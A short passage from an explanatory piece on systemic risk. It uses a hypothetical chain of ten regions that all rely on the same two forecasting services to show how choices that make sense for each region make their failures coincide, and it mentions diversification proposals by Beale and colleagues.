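Now suppose every regional manager chooses to average the forecasts of the same two leading services. Averaging cancels out all but the largest tenth of errors. Each region then fails on only 0.2% of days, so the choice is sensible for each manager, but all ten regions fail on the same days. With 50 repairs a day, the average loss rises from about 1,140 agent-days per day of operation to about 2,010.

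The chain would be better off with the two leading services if staff could restore every agent within a day, because the loss would then depend only on the number of failures, and there would be a fifth as many. With slower repairs, each manager's records would still show an improvement, and only someone looking at all ten regions would see the danger.

Beale and colleagues suggest that regulators could reward banks for diversifying in different ways. Head office can act more directly by assigning different forecasting services, models and security programs to different regions. Some managers would then have to accept a product they consider second-best.
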